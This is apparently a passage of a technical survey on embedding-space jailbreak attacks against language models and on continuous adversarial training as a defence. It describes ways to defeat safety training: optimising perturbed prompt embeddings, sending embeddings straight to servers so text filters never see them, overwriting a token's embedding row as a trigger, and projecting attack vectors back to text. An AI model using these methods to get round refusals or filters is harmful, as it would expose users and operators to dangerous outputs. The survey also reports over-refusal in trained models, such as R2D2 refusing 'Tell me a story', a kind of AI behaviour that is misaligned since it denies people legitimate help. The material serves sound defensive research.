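Defence here falls to the sites that host models and to anyone who downloads them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners. Yuan and colleagues argue that such scans often miss manipulation of the embedding layer, and call for integrity checks there. One such check would compare the vectors that reach the first layer with the rows of the original developer's embedding table. For ordinary text with no added perturbation, the two should match. A safe format for the weights would not by itself protect a user who also ran program files that came with them.

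Some server software accepts embedding vectors directly. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how to send them to vLLM, a program for serving open models. The operator has to turn the option on, and the page recommends doing so only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar option and suggests legitimate uses for it, such as storing the embeddings of frequent prompts or keeping the text of sensitive ones off the server.

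An outsider would still need the server model's weights to optimise vectors for it. If the model is open, they could optimise the vectors on their own copy and send them to the operator's server. Such a request skips the tokenizer and the embedding lookup, as NVIDIA documents for its Dynamo software, so a filter that checks prompts as text can't check it. A filter on the model's answers would still work, and the operator can block these requests by leaving embedding input turned off.

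vLLM's warning concerns crashes, not jailbreaks, and the option has also caused an ordinary security flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how a malformed set of embeddings could corrupt the server's memory and possibly let an attacker run code there. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1. It had nothing to do with the model's safety training.

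### Do tampering attacks predict text attacks?

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defends unrealistic attacks by analogy with engineering, where a building must withstand several times its expected load. The analogy works only if failure under the extra load is informative about failure in normal use. Che and colleagues tested this by comparing text attacks with "model tampering" attacks, which change a model's weights or internal vectors. They count embedding attacks as tampering.

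They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology using eight methods, and saved the model at eight stages of each, which gave 64 versions. They added one version from other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six tampering attacks, and measured success by accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The embedding attack had an $\ell_2$ bound. Every attack had to work across many questions, so that it could not succeed just by forcing the model to give a particular answer.

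Circuit breaking, one of the eight methods, scored highest overall for removing the biology knowledge while preserving other abilities. It cut accuracy on the test from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best text attack raised accuracy to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who used only text attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

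Across the 65 models, the embedding attack tended to recover more knowledge from those where the best text attack also recovered more. Fine-tuning was the more conservative test, since the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to the text results they used to predict a model's worst case under text attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

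The evidence for embedding attacks is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a text attack that most of the researchers could not see. Only pruning (which deletes the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text still correlated clearly with the text attack's success. Fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the text attack on 60 models. In a separate test of jailbreaks on nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and eight stages of one training run are not independent observations. A strong result from an embedding attack may justify a harder search for a text attack, but it does not measure how likely that search is to succeed.

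### Adaptive attacks in text

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed a large amount of computation. Attackers' reported success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. Against circuit breakers, a language model that learned from feedback to write better prompts succeeded on every HarmBench request tested.

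The weakness could therefore also be exploited with text that a user can type. But the 2024 embedding attack had not shown a weakness specific to circuit breakers, since it defeated ordinary models equally often. It had given good reason to doubt a claim of robustness, and the text attack then provided the evidence that matters for a closed model.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based searches for text still unreliable and generally recommend working with text directly. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition they ran together broke every case. A failed embedding attack or text search therefore does not show that a person would also fail. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and that evaluators should aim to try as hard as possible to break the defence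 and fail.

They also warn that automatic judges make mistakes that attacks can exploit, so they checked their own successes by hand. *TamperBench* also measures general ability after each attack. A model that no longer refuses but has lost much of its competence is less useful to an attacker, and the refusal rate alone would not show that loss.

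## 2024 to 2026: training models against small perturbations

In continuous adversarial training, a developer runs an embedding attack on every harmful prompt in a training set and teaches the model to refuse anyway. This is practical because each attack needs only a few gradient steps. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed the method for chat models in May 2024, and their models became better at refusing jailbreaks made of ordinary text, which the training had not included. Other researchers have since tried to explain this improvement, and some have found that the method makes models much less useful.

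Two methods from 2020, SMART and FreeLB, had already perturbed embeddings while training text classifiers such as BERT, but to improve performance on language tasks rather than to resist jailbreaks. For chat models, the closest predecessor was R2D2, which HarmBench introduced. R2D2 runs GCG during training, so the model learns to refuse requests followed by real adversarial suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted similar protection without the computation GCG requires.

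### An attack inside the training loop

Each training example has a harmful prompt $x$, a target output $y^\star$ and a refusal $y^{\text{safe}}$. For the pancake model, these could be "How do I make pancakes?", "Sure, here is a pancake recipe:" and "Sorry, I can't do that". Xhonneux and colleagues used that refusal throughout.

The inner attack adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each prompt token and searches for the perturbations that make the target output most likely:

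$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i} \; -\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid E(x) + \delta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed during the attack. The search takes ten signed gradient steps. The outer step then holds the perturbation fixed and changes the weights to lower

$$-\log p_\theta(y^{\text{safe}} \mid E(x)+\delta^\star) + \log p_\theta(y^\star \mid E(x)+\delta^\star) - \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u),$$

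averaged over the training data. This makes the refusal more likely and the target output less likely, even with the perturbation in place. The pair $(x_u, y_u)$ is an ordinary request with its answer, and it keeps the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

The logarithm of the target's probability can fall without limit, so training could keep lowering it even as the model got worse at everything else. In early experiments, models stopped answering harmless requests when this term dominated training. The researchers therefore set a cut-off below which further decreases have almost no effect on training, and called this version of the method CAT. A second version, CAPO, trains the model towards a fixed margin between refusal and target output, measured relative to the original model. The fixed margin discourages large changes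 to the model, so CAPO does not need ordinary conversations in its training data.

Xhonneux and colleagues state the radius $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the model's average embedding length: 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. Their appendix lists 0.3 for the CAT versions of the two smaller models, so those may have been trained with larger perturbations than the main text states. At a radius of 0.05, each vector stays very close to the embedding of the word the user typed. Even at the tightest setting Xu and colleagues tabulated, the corners of their clipping box are about 100 times that radius from its centre.

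### How much cheaper it is

R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to update one adversarial suffix, while the continuous attack needs 10 of each. Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes in a full training run for R2D2 and 552,960 for CAPO, and therefore claim that CAPO takes 299 times less computation. CAT needs 234,000 passes, about 708 times fewer than R2D2.

The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training Zephyr-7B costs 192 dollars with R2D2 and 20 dollars with CAT. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar discrepancy for a related method, which used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. This is probably partly because nearly all of GCG's passes are forward passes,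 which take less compute than backward passes and are easy to run in large batches.

### Which text attacks it stops

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests with three text attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN evolves longer jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the attack success rate before and after training.

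| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
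| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

(The original table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the list of training settings indicate CAT.)

After training, GCG was much less effective against every model. PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral, and it succeeded as often against the CAT version of Phi-3-mini as against the original. In a sanity check, Xhonneux and colleagues confirmed that an unbounded embedding attack still broke all the trained models.

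Dékány and colleagues retrained newer models with CAT and again found that it protected against suffixes much better than against rewritten requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5%, but PAIR's fell only from 82.5% to 72.5%. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, while PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. They also tested the released CAT version of Zephyr, where PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests, compared with 10% in the original paper.

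Results are least consistent for Llama-2-7B. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) tested the released CAT model and found that GCG succeeded on 30% of requests, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 42.5% to 5%. With 40 requests, the 95% Wilson intervals for the CAT model are about 1 to 17% for the original result and 18 to 45% for the later one, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Differences in the strength of the GCG search and in the criteria for harmful responses could both contribute.

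### Whether the attack is necessary

The trained models might have improved only because they saw more examples of refusals. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with CAPO's loss but no perturbation. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by the same amount on Phi-3-mini, a difference of one request out of 40 in each case. When they trained Gemma with just one attack step per example, the rate fell by 62.5 points.

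This is good evidence that CAPO needs the attack. Whether CAT needs it is less clear, because CAT uses a different loss and Xhonneux and colleagues did not report the same test for it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B without perturbations to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% for GCG and from 48.8% to 13.5% for supplied openings, but rose from 8.9% to 14.3% for PAIR. Ordinary refusal training can therefore provide some of the protection, depending on the model, the data and the loss.

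Xhonneux and colleagues also compared the continuous attack's loss with GCG's loss on the same models. They report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) and suggest that continuous attacks could partly replace compute-intensive text attacks in evaluations.

The two numbers together reveal how many models were in the comparison. For exactly four data points, the usual two-sided p-value of a correlation $r$ is

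$$p = 1 - |r|,$$

so a p-value of 0.0075 gives a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. With three points, a correlation that rounds to 0.99 would have a p-value of at least 0.06, and with five points, at most about 0.002. The result therefore appears to come from four models, all of them versions of Gemma-2B that the researchers trained with CAPO. It shows that, within this small family, versions that resisted one attack also resisted the other. It cannot show how well the relationship holds for other models or training methods.

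### A ball that may contain no other token

Text jailbreaks replace or add whole tokens, whereas continuous adversarial training moves each prompt token's embedding within a small distance of its original position and adds no tokens. If no other token's embedding lies within that distance, the model trains on no prompt that a user could type except the original.

Published measurements suggest that the ball around a token's embedding usually contains no other token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour. The smallest distance is 0.030 and the median is 0.106, while the perturbations in that work have a radius of 0.001 to 0.002. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when slightly perturbed embeddings were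 mapped back to the nearest token, the result was the original token, even though the vectors had changed substantially.

Neither work used the models or radii of Xhonneux and colleagues, but we can estimate from geometry how similar two embeddings must be to fall within such a radius. If two embeddings of average length are at most a tenth of that length apart, the angle between them is less than 6 degrees. Some pairs may be this close. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a word with a leading space and the same word without one are separate tokens, often with similar embeddings. Swapping one for the other hardly changes the request, though, so it doesn't explain protection against jailbreaks.

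However, the size of a perturbation does not reliably predict how much it affects the output. To a first approximation, moving an embedding by $\Delta$ changes the loss by $g \cdot \Delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. The inner attack can move the embedding along the gradient, so within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ it can change the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. An attacker who swaps tokens can only move the embedding to that of another token, and most of these moves are nearly at right angles to the gradient.

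Suppose a vocabulary has 32,000 embeddings of length 1, pointing in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The typical dot product of an embedding with the gradient $g$ is then $\|g\|_2/64$, or about $0.016\|g\|_2$, and the largest of the 32,000 is about $0.065\|g\|_2$. Under a linear approximation, the best single token swap would change the loss roughly as much as a perturbation of radius 0.05 to 0.1, although it moves the vector much farther. Real embeddings are not random, and the approximation is unreliable over the distance of a swap. But this rough calculation makes it plausible that a model trained against the worst perturbation in a tiny ball also learns to withstand many token changes.

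The same reasoning could explain why rewritten requests succeed more often. PAIR can change every word and the whole framing of a request, so the effect may be much larger than that of any perturbation within the ball.

### A theory for a simpler model

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, April 2026) gave the first theoretical analysis of why the protection carries over. Fu and Wang replaced the language model with a linear transformer, a simplified network that is easier to analyse, and the refusal task with linear regression.

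The model receives $N$ examples, each a vector paired with a number, and must predict the number for a new vector. This is in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input. The network first multiplies each vector by an embedding matrix $W$. During training, an attacker moves each embedded example by up to $\epsilon$, which corresponds to continuous adversarial training. During testing, an attacker moves the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ before the embedding step, which corresponds to a jailbreak suffix.

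Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under the test attack is at most

$$O\left(\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The radius appears only in the denominator, so with everything else fixed, a larger training radius lowers the bound. Its effect depends on its size relative to $\sigma_{\min}$. A radius of half $\sigma_{\min}$ increases the denominator by about 6%, while a radius of twice $\sigma_{\min}$ makes it 17 times as large.

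The bound leaves gaps in Fu and Wang's claim that it "clearly explains" why the training works on language models. An upper bound can fall without the actual error falling. They also trained the model on a simpler loss, always at least as large as the real one, to make the problem solvable. And because the singular values are those of the matrix after training, the benefit of a larger radius could disappear if it led to a matrix that stretched vectors more. Doubling both the radius and all the singular values, for example, leaves the fraction unchanged.

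The test attack also doesn't change tokens. Fu and Wang point out that a language model's embedding lookup is a matrix multiplication too, if each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1. But a user can only replace one such list with another, which is a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, whereas the attacker in the theory can move an example by any amount up to $\rho$. The theory therefore connects perturbations before and after the embedding step, but doesn't show why small perturbations should be a substitute for changes of whole tokens.

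Their formula for the trained model's prediction also implies that, with the matrix fixed, the prediction shrinks towards zero as the radius grows. A model that always predicts zero is immune to the attack because its answer doesn't depend on the examples, but it is useless for regression. The bound's constant term allows for this. A chat model that refused every request would be robust in the same way.

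Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius on Gemma but reported the result inconsistently. In the main text, they associate larger radii with more robustness and less usefulness, which fits the theory. In the appendix, they report that GCG's loss fell from about 14.9 to near zero as the radius rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, which would mean that the models became easier for GCG to attack. Both accounts describe a trade-off, and the most robust versions scored close to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

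### What the training costs in usefulness

Fu and Wang also trained six language models with CAT at a radius of 0.05 and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, five times each. To measure usefulness, they used a judge model to compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good.

The table also includes ER-CAT, the paper's own variant. ER-CAT adds a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values, because the bound is smallest when none of them is very large or very small.

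| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
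| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

On Mistral-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate by nine tenths, but the share of comparisons the model won fell from 91% to 16%. PAIR's success rate on the same model fell from 56.0% to 12.2%, a much larger drop than Xhonneux and colleagues had seen. Some of this robustness may arise only because the model no longer answers any kind of request well. Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its usefulness, so the loss varies greatly between models.

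ER-CAT did better than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral, but worse on Llama-3.1, where the win rate fell to 29.7%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new penalty, because Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and a lower weight could preserve usefulness by itself. When they varied the strength of the penalty fivefold, usefulness and robustness showed no clear trend, which they attribute to the optimiser. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 would help separate the effect of the penalty from that of the weight.

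Other tests suggest less harm to a model's usefulness. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with CAT, its MMLU score fell only from 54.4% to 53.6%, and it still answered all 40 simple, harmless requests. They used an earlier release of Mistral and different training settings from Fu and Wang, so their model may have been less damaged. But multiple-choice tests such as MMLU also miss a common problem, excessive refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that evaluators usually run these tests without the chat markers, while a model may refuse too much only when the markers are present.

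This was clearest in R2D2, which refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, so the model had learned to refuse requests phrased that way. With the chat markers on, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. The other models trained with CAT or CAPO each refused at most 20.

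Dékány and colleagues tested for excessive refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. The original Zephyr complied with 98.8% of them and the released CAT version with 50.8%, although the CAT version had answered 97.5% of the 40 simpler requests. For Qwen2.5-32B, compliance fell from 98.8% to 42.0%.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the attack from the embeddings to the model's internal vectors. Their method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the vectors at the prompt positions in several layers, each within its own $\ell_2$ ball, to make a harmful answer more likely. In Llama-2-7B, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Deeper layers represent more abstract features of a text, so they expected perturbing them to help suppress the harmful behaviour itself and not only particular inputs that lead to it.

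On Llama-2-7B, adding the hidden-layer attack to embedding-space training gave the best average robustness, with about the same number of passes. On Llama-3-8B, the combination reduced GCG's success rate to 0.9% and PAIR's to 3.3%, both well below the rates after refusal training alone. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report embedding-space training alone for Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear how much the hidden-layer attack contributed. They still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

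Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Dékany and colleagues measured the share of requests on which at least one of their attacks succeeded. This share was 40% for the released Llama-3 model but 67.5% for a version they trained with the public code. In their two attempts with Zephyr, it was 97.5% and 52.5%. The attempt that reached 52.5% also lowered the model's MMLU score from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

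### Starting from a paraphrase

Training inside a small ball protects better against suffixes than against rewritten requests. To address this, *MixAT* (Dékány et al.) rewrites the request in half the harmful examples using one of 40 persuasion strategies, a technique known as PAP, and then runs the continuous attack around the embeddings of the rewritten text. The radius can stay small because the rewritten request is already a jailbreak attempt.

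Their results for Zephyr-7B separate the effects of paraphrases and perturbations. The column for any attack covers six jailbreak methods and the plain request.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
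| Both, on separate examples | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases alone left the model vulnerable to GCG, and training on perturbations alone left it vulnerable to paraphrases. Training on both removed most of this vulnerability. Perturbing the paraphrases worked slightly better than using the two on separate examples, but the difference was only three requests out of 40. Adding GCG suffixes improved robustness further but took about eight times as much compute.

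Dékány and colleagues also tried preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded doubled on both Zephyr and Llama-3. A fixed set of attacks soon becomes outdated because every update changes the model's weaknesses. A continuous attack takes little enough compute to rerun after each update.

In the paper's summary, the rate at which at least one attack succeeds against MixAT is below 20%, but on Llama-3-8B it was 25%. MixAT also reduced that model's compliance with XSTest prompts from 98.0% to 40.0%, compared with 48.4% under CAT, so the advantage in usefulness that MixAT had on Zephyr did not extend to Llama-3-8B.

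### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang and colleagues left the attack alone and changed how training combines the examples. CAT and CAPO average the loss over all harmful examples, so a few prompts on which the model still fails can have little influence. The new method, WARDEN, gives example $i$ with loss $L_i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda + \kappa}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and the training adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and the denominator is 1, the harder one gets 88% of the weight. If the denominator is 10, it gets 55%, close to an ordinary average. The formula comes from minimising the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of equal weights. That distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory.

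On Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and CAT's from 10.0% to between 5.6% and 5.8%, depending on $\lambda$. Usefulness stayed about the same there, but some other models refused more harmless requests. One version reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 6.3% to zero, but the share of the 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. With CAPO on Zephyr, that share fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known hard examples does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

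### Text examples can do as well

Adding continuous attacks to training does not always help, even when they take little compute. *SecPO* (October 2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ignore prompt injections using direct preference optimization, either on a fixed set of text attacks or with ten extra vectors that an inner attack optimized during training. Injections succeeded in 1.8% of test cases with the fixed text attacks, and in 2.2% to 7.0% across six configurations with the extra vectors.

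The vectors started from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of", and the researchers tried three positions for them. This method differs from keeping a harmful prompt's own embeddings inside a small ball, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier findings on jailbreaks. But it shows that a continuous attack can add computation without improving on a good set of text examples.

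## From adversarial embeddings back to tokens

Someone who has found vectors that defeat a model's safety training may want to turn them into text, because a hosted model usually accepts only text. This is much harder than the table lookup that converts text to vectors, because the vectors an attack produces are rarely near any token's embedding. Two papers from 2026 leave the prompt's text unchanged and perturb its embeddings instead. Both report high success rates, but their perturbations may be much larger than a reader would assume from the unchanged text.

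### Which texts an embedding attack covers

An unrestricted embedding attack can in principle do at least as well as any text of the same length, but Xu and colleagues' clipped attack is sure to match only texts whose token embeddings all lie inside the box. A text with even one token outside the box could have a lower loss than any vectors the attacker is allowed to use.

How much lower the text's loss can be depends on how fast the loss changes. Clipping the text's embeddings moves them into the box. If they move a total distance $D$, and the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the clipped embeddings have a loss at most $KD$ above that of the text. The clipped attack can therefore nearly match a text whose tokens lie just outside the box. For a large language model, however, $K$ may be too large for this bound to be useful.

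A sequence of tokens cannot always produce the same output as an equally long sequence of vectors. Chen and colleagues made a model produce 150 random characters from a single free vector. With greedy decoding, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce at most 32,000 different outputs from one-token inputs, so almost no string of 150 random characters can be produced from a single token.

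### Nearest-token projection

The simplest way to turn adversarial embeddings back into text is to replace each vector with the nearest token. For example, suppose an attack on the four-token vocabulary from the clipping example, with embeddings $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, ends at $(0.6, 0.9)$. The nearest token is $(1, 0)$, at a distance of 0.98. If the attack works only within 0.3 of the vector it found, this token will probably fail.

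The choice of token also depends on how the attacker measures distance. The vector makes an angle of 56 degrees with $(1, 0)$ and 34 degrees with $(0, 2)$, so an attacker using cosine similarity, which compares only direction, would choose the token at $(0, 2)$ instead.

Vectors from a real attack can be much farther from the vocabulary. At $\alpha = 5$, a corner of the clipping box is about five typical embedding lengths from the vocabulary mean. If the longest token embedding is about 1.5 times the average length, as in the Llama-based model that Qi, Liu and colleagues measured, the nearest token is at least 3.5 typical embedding lengths from that corner.

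Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tested projection on a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. To try to keep the model reasoning forever, they placed one free vector before a maths problem and optimised it to make words such as "Wait" and "But" likely after each step. With the vector, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 problems, compared with 2% of the time without it.

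When Zhang and colleagues projected the vector onto its nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation. They conclude that projection usually moves the vector farther than the attack can tolerate. To check this, they trained two vectors separately and tested points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so the attack tolerated small displacements. After projection, the loss was high along the whole line.

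They also tried to make the attack more tolerant by adding random noise during optimisation. The optimisation still converged with noise ten times as large as the spread of the model's embedding values, but projection failed as before. One possible reason is that an optimiser can make a vector robust to noise by lengthening it, which also moves it farther from the tokens. Random noise also lies mostly outside the few directions that matter to the attack, while projection can remove exactly those components.

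Projecting every few hundred steps during optimisation didn't work either. The loss jumped at each projection, and the jumps did not shrink over time. Using other distance measures or a longer sequence of ten vectors also failed. These tests used one model and ten test problems, and they aimed to cause endless reasoning rather than a jailbreak. But the explanation, that projection moves the vector too far, does not depend on the goal.

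Zhang and colleagues eventually overwrote a token's row in the embedding table with their vector, so that typing the token would trigger the attack. The victim must run this altered model for the attack to work, as in Yuan and colleagues' embedding poisoning.

Even when projection gives readable text, the text may be unrelated to what the vectors do. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu et al., 2021) trained vectors to make GPT-2 perform classification tasks, with a penalty that kept the vectors close to an unrelated text. It used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On a sentiment task, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest tokens matched the unrelated text with an overlap score of 98.1%. Matching the text without losing accuracy was easier with larger models and longer prompts, and difficult with only four vectors.

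### Relaxing the choice of token

Some attacks prepare for the return to text while they optimise. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, replace each token with a weighted mixture of tokens and adjust the weights by gradient descent, while controlling the error that the mixing introduces. If $w_v$ is the weight of token $v$, the model receives

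$$\sum_{v \in V} w_v E(v), \qquad w_v \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{v \in V} w_v = 1.$$

A single token is a mixture with all its weight on that token, so any text can be represented as a sequence of mixtures. Mixtures also stay closer to the vocabulary than the corners of the clipping box do, because a mixture's norm can't exceed the largest norm among the token embeddings.

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from similar mixtures and allows fewer tokens in each as the model gets more of the target output right. The paper reports that reducing a mixture to one token in a single step raised the loss sharply. If the weights are spread evenly over $m$ tokens, their distance from the nearest single-token choice is $\sqrt{1 - 1/m}$, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.99 for a hundred. Narrowing the mixture gradually gives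 the optimiser time to adapt.

Chacko and colleagues instead optimise free vectors with a penalty that pulls them towards the vocabulary mean, then replace each one with its nearest token. A vector at the mean is only about one embedding length from a typical token, so projection moves it less than it would move a vector at a corner of the clipping box.

These methods show that an attack found by continuous search can still work after projection to tokens. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Hu and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 96.2% with slightly less computation than GCG, which reached 53.8%. Across five models, Chacko and colleagues' method reached between 31.5% and 60.5% on the stricter of their two scoring thresholds. Schwinn and colleagues' method, which has no such penalty, reached between 5% and 24.5% in the same tests. Some of these models may have complied with a few requests even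 without an attack.

The results vary widely between models. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) attacks process reward models, which score the steps in a chain of reasoning. It uses mixtures on the grounds that free vectors do not occur in practice. The attack raised one model's score from 0.237 to 0.954, but lowered another's from 0.658 to 0.437. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based searches for text unreliable, yet their own search succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt.

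### Perturbing a prompt in place

In April 2026, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, described an attack that adds nothing to the prompt. For the pancake model, the attacker looks up the embeddings of "How do I make pancakes?" and shifts them by gradient descent to make the target output likely. A penalty discourages large shifts, so the attacker minimises

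$$\mathcal{L}(z) + \lambda\|z - E(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $E(x)$ contains the prompt's original embeddings. Chacko and colleagues' penalty has the same form but is centred on the vocabulary mean.

The attack also changes the embeddings of the chat markers around the prompt, which an ordinary user cannot change. If the model still refuses, the attacker starts again from the original embeddings with a different target output, up to three times. The model then generates its answer from the perturbed prompt alone. This avoids a doubt about Schwinn and colleagues' results, where the model may have been given the target output as input before generating the rest of its answer.

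Li, Fung and colleagues suggest that other researchers may have avoided this approach for fear of destroying the request's meaning, a concern they call unfounded. When they mapped each perturbed vector to its nearest token by cosine similarity, they recovered the original prompt exactly on all four models tested.

They compared the attack with GCG, with Schwinn and colleagues' appended vectors, and with BEAST, which builds a suffix of real tokens using a gradient-free search. Each cell in the table gives two success rates on the 520 instructions released with GCG. The string match only checks for refusal phrases. The judge score counts an answer as a success only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both rate it harmful.

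| Model | In-place (string / judge) | Appended vectors (string / judge) | GCG (string / judge) | BEAST (string / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71% / 79% | 70% / 46% | 81% / 29% | 24% / 25% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60% / 72% | 41% / 49% | 55% / 38% | 10% / 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% / 73% | 19% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 28% / 5% |
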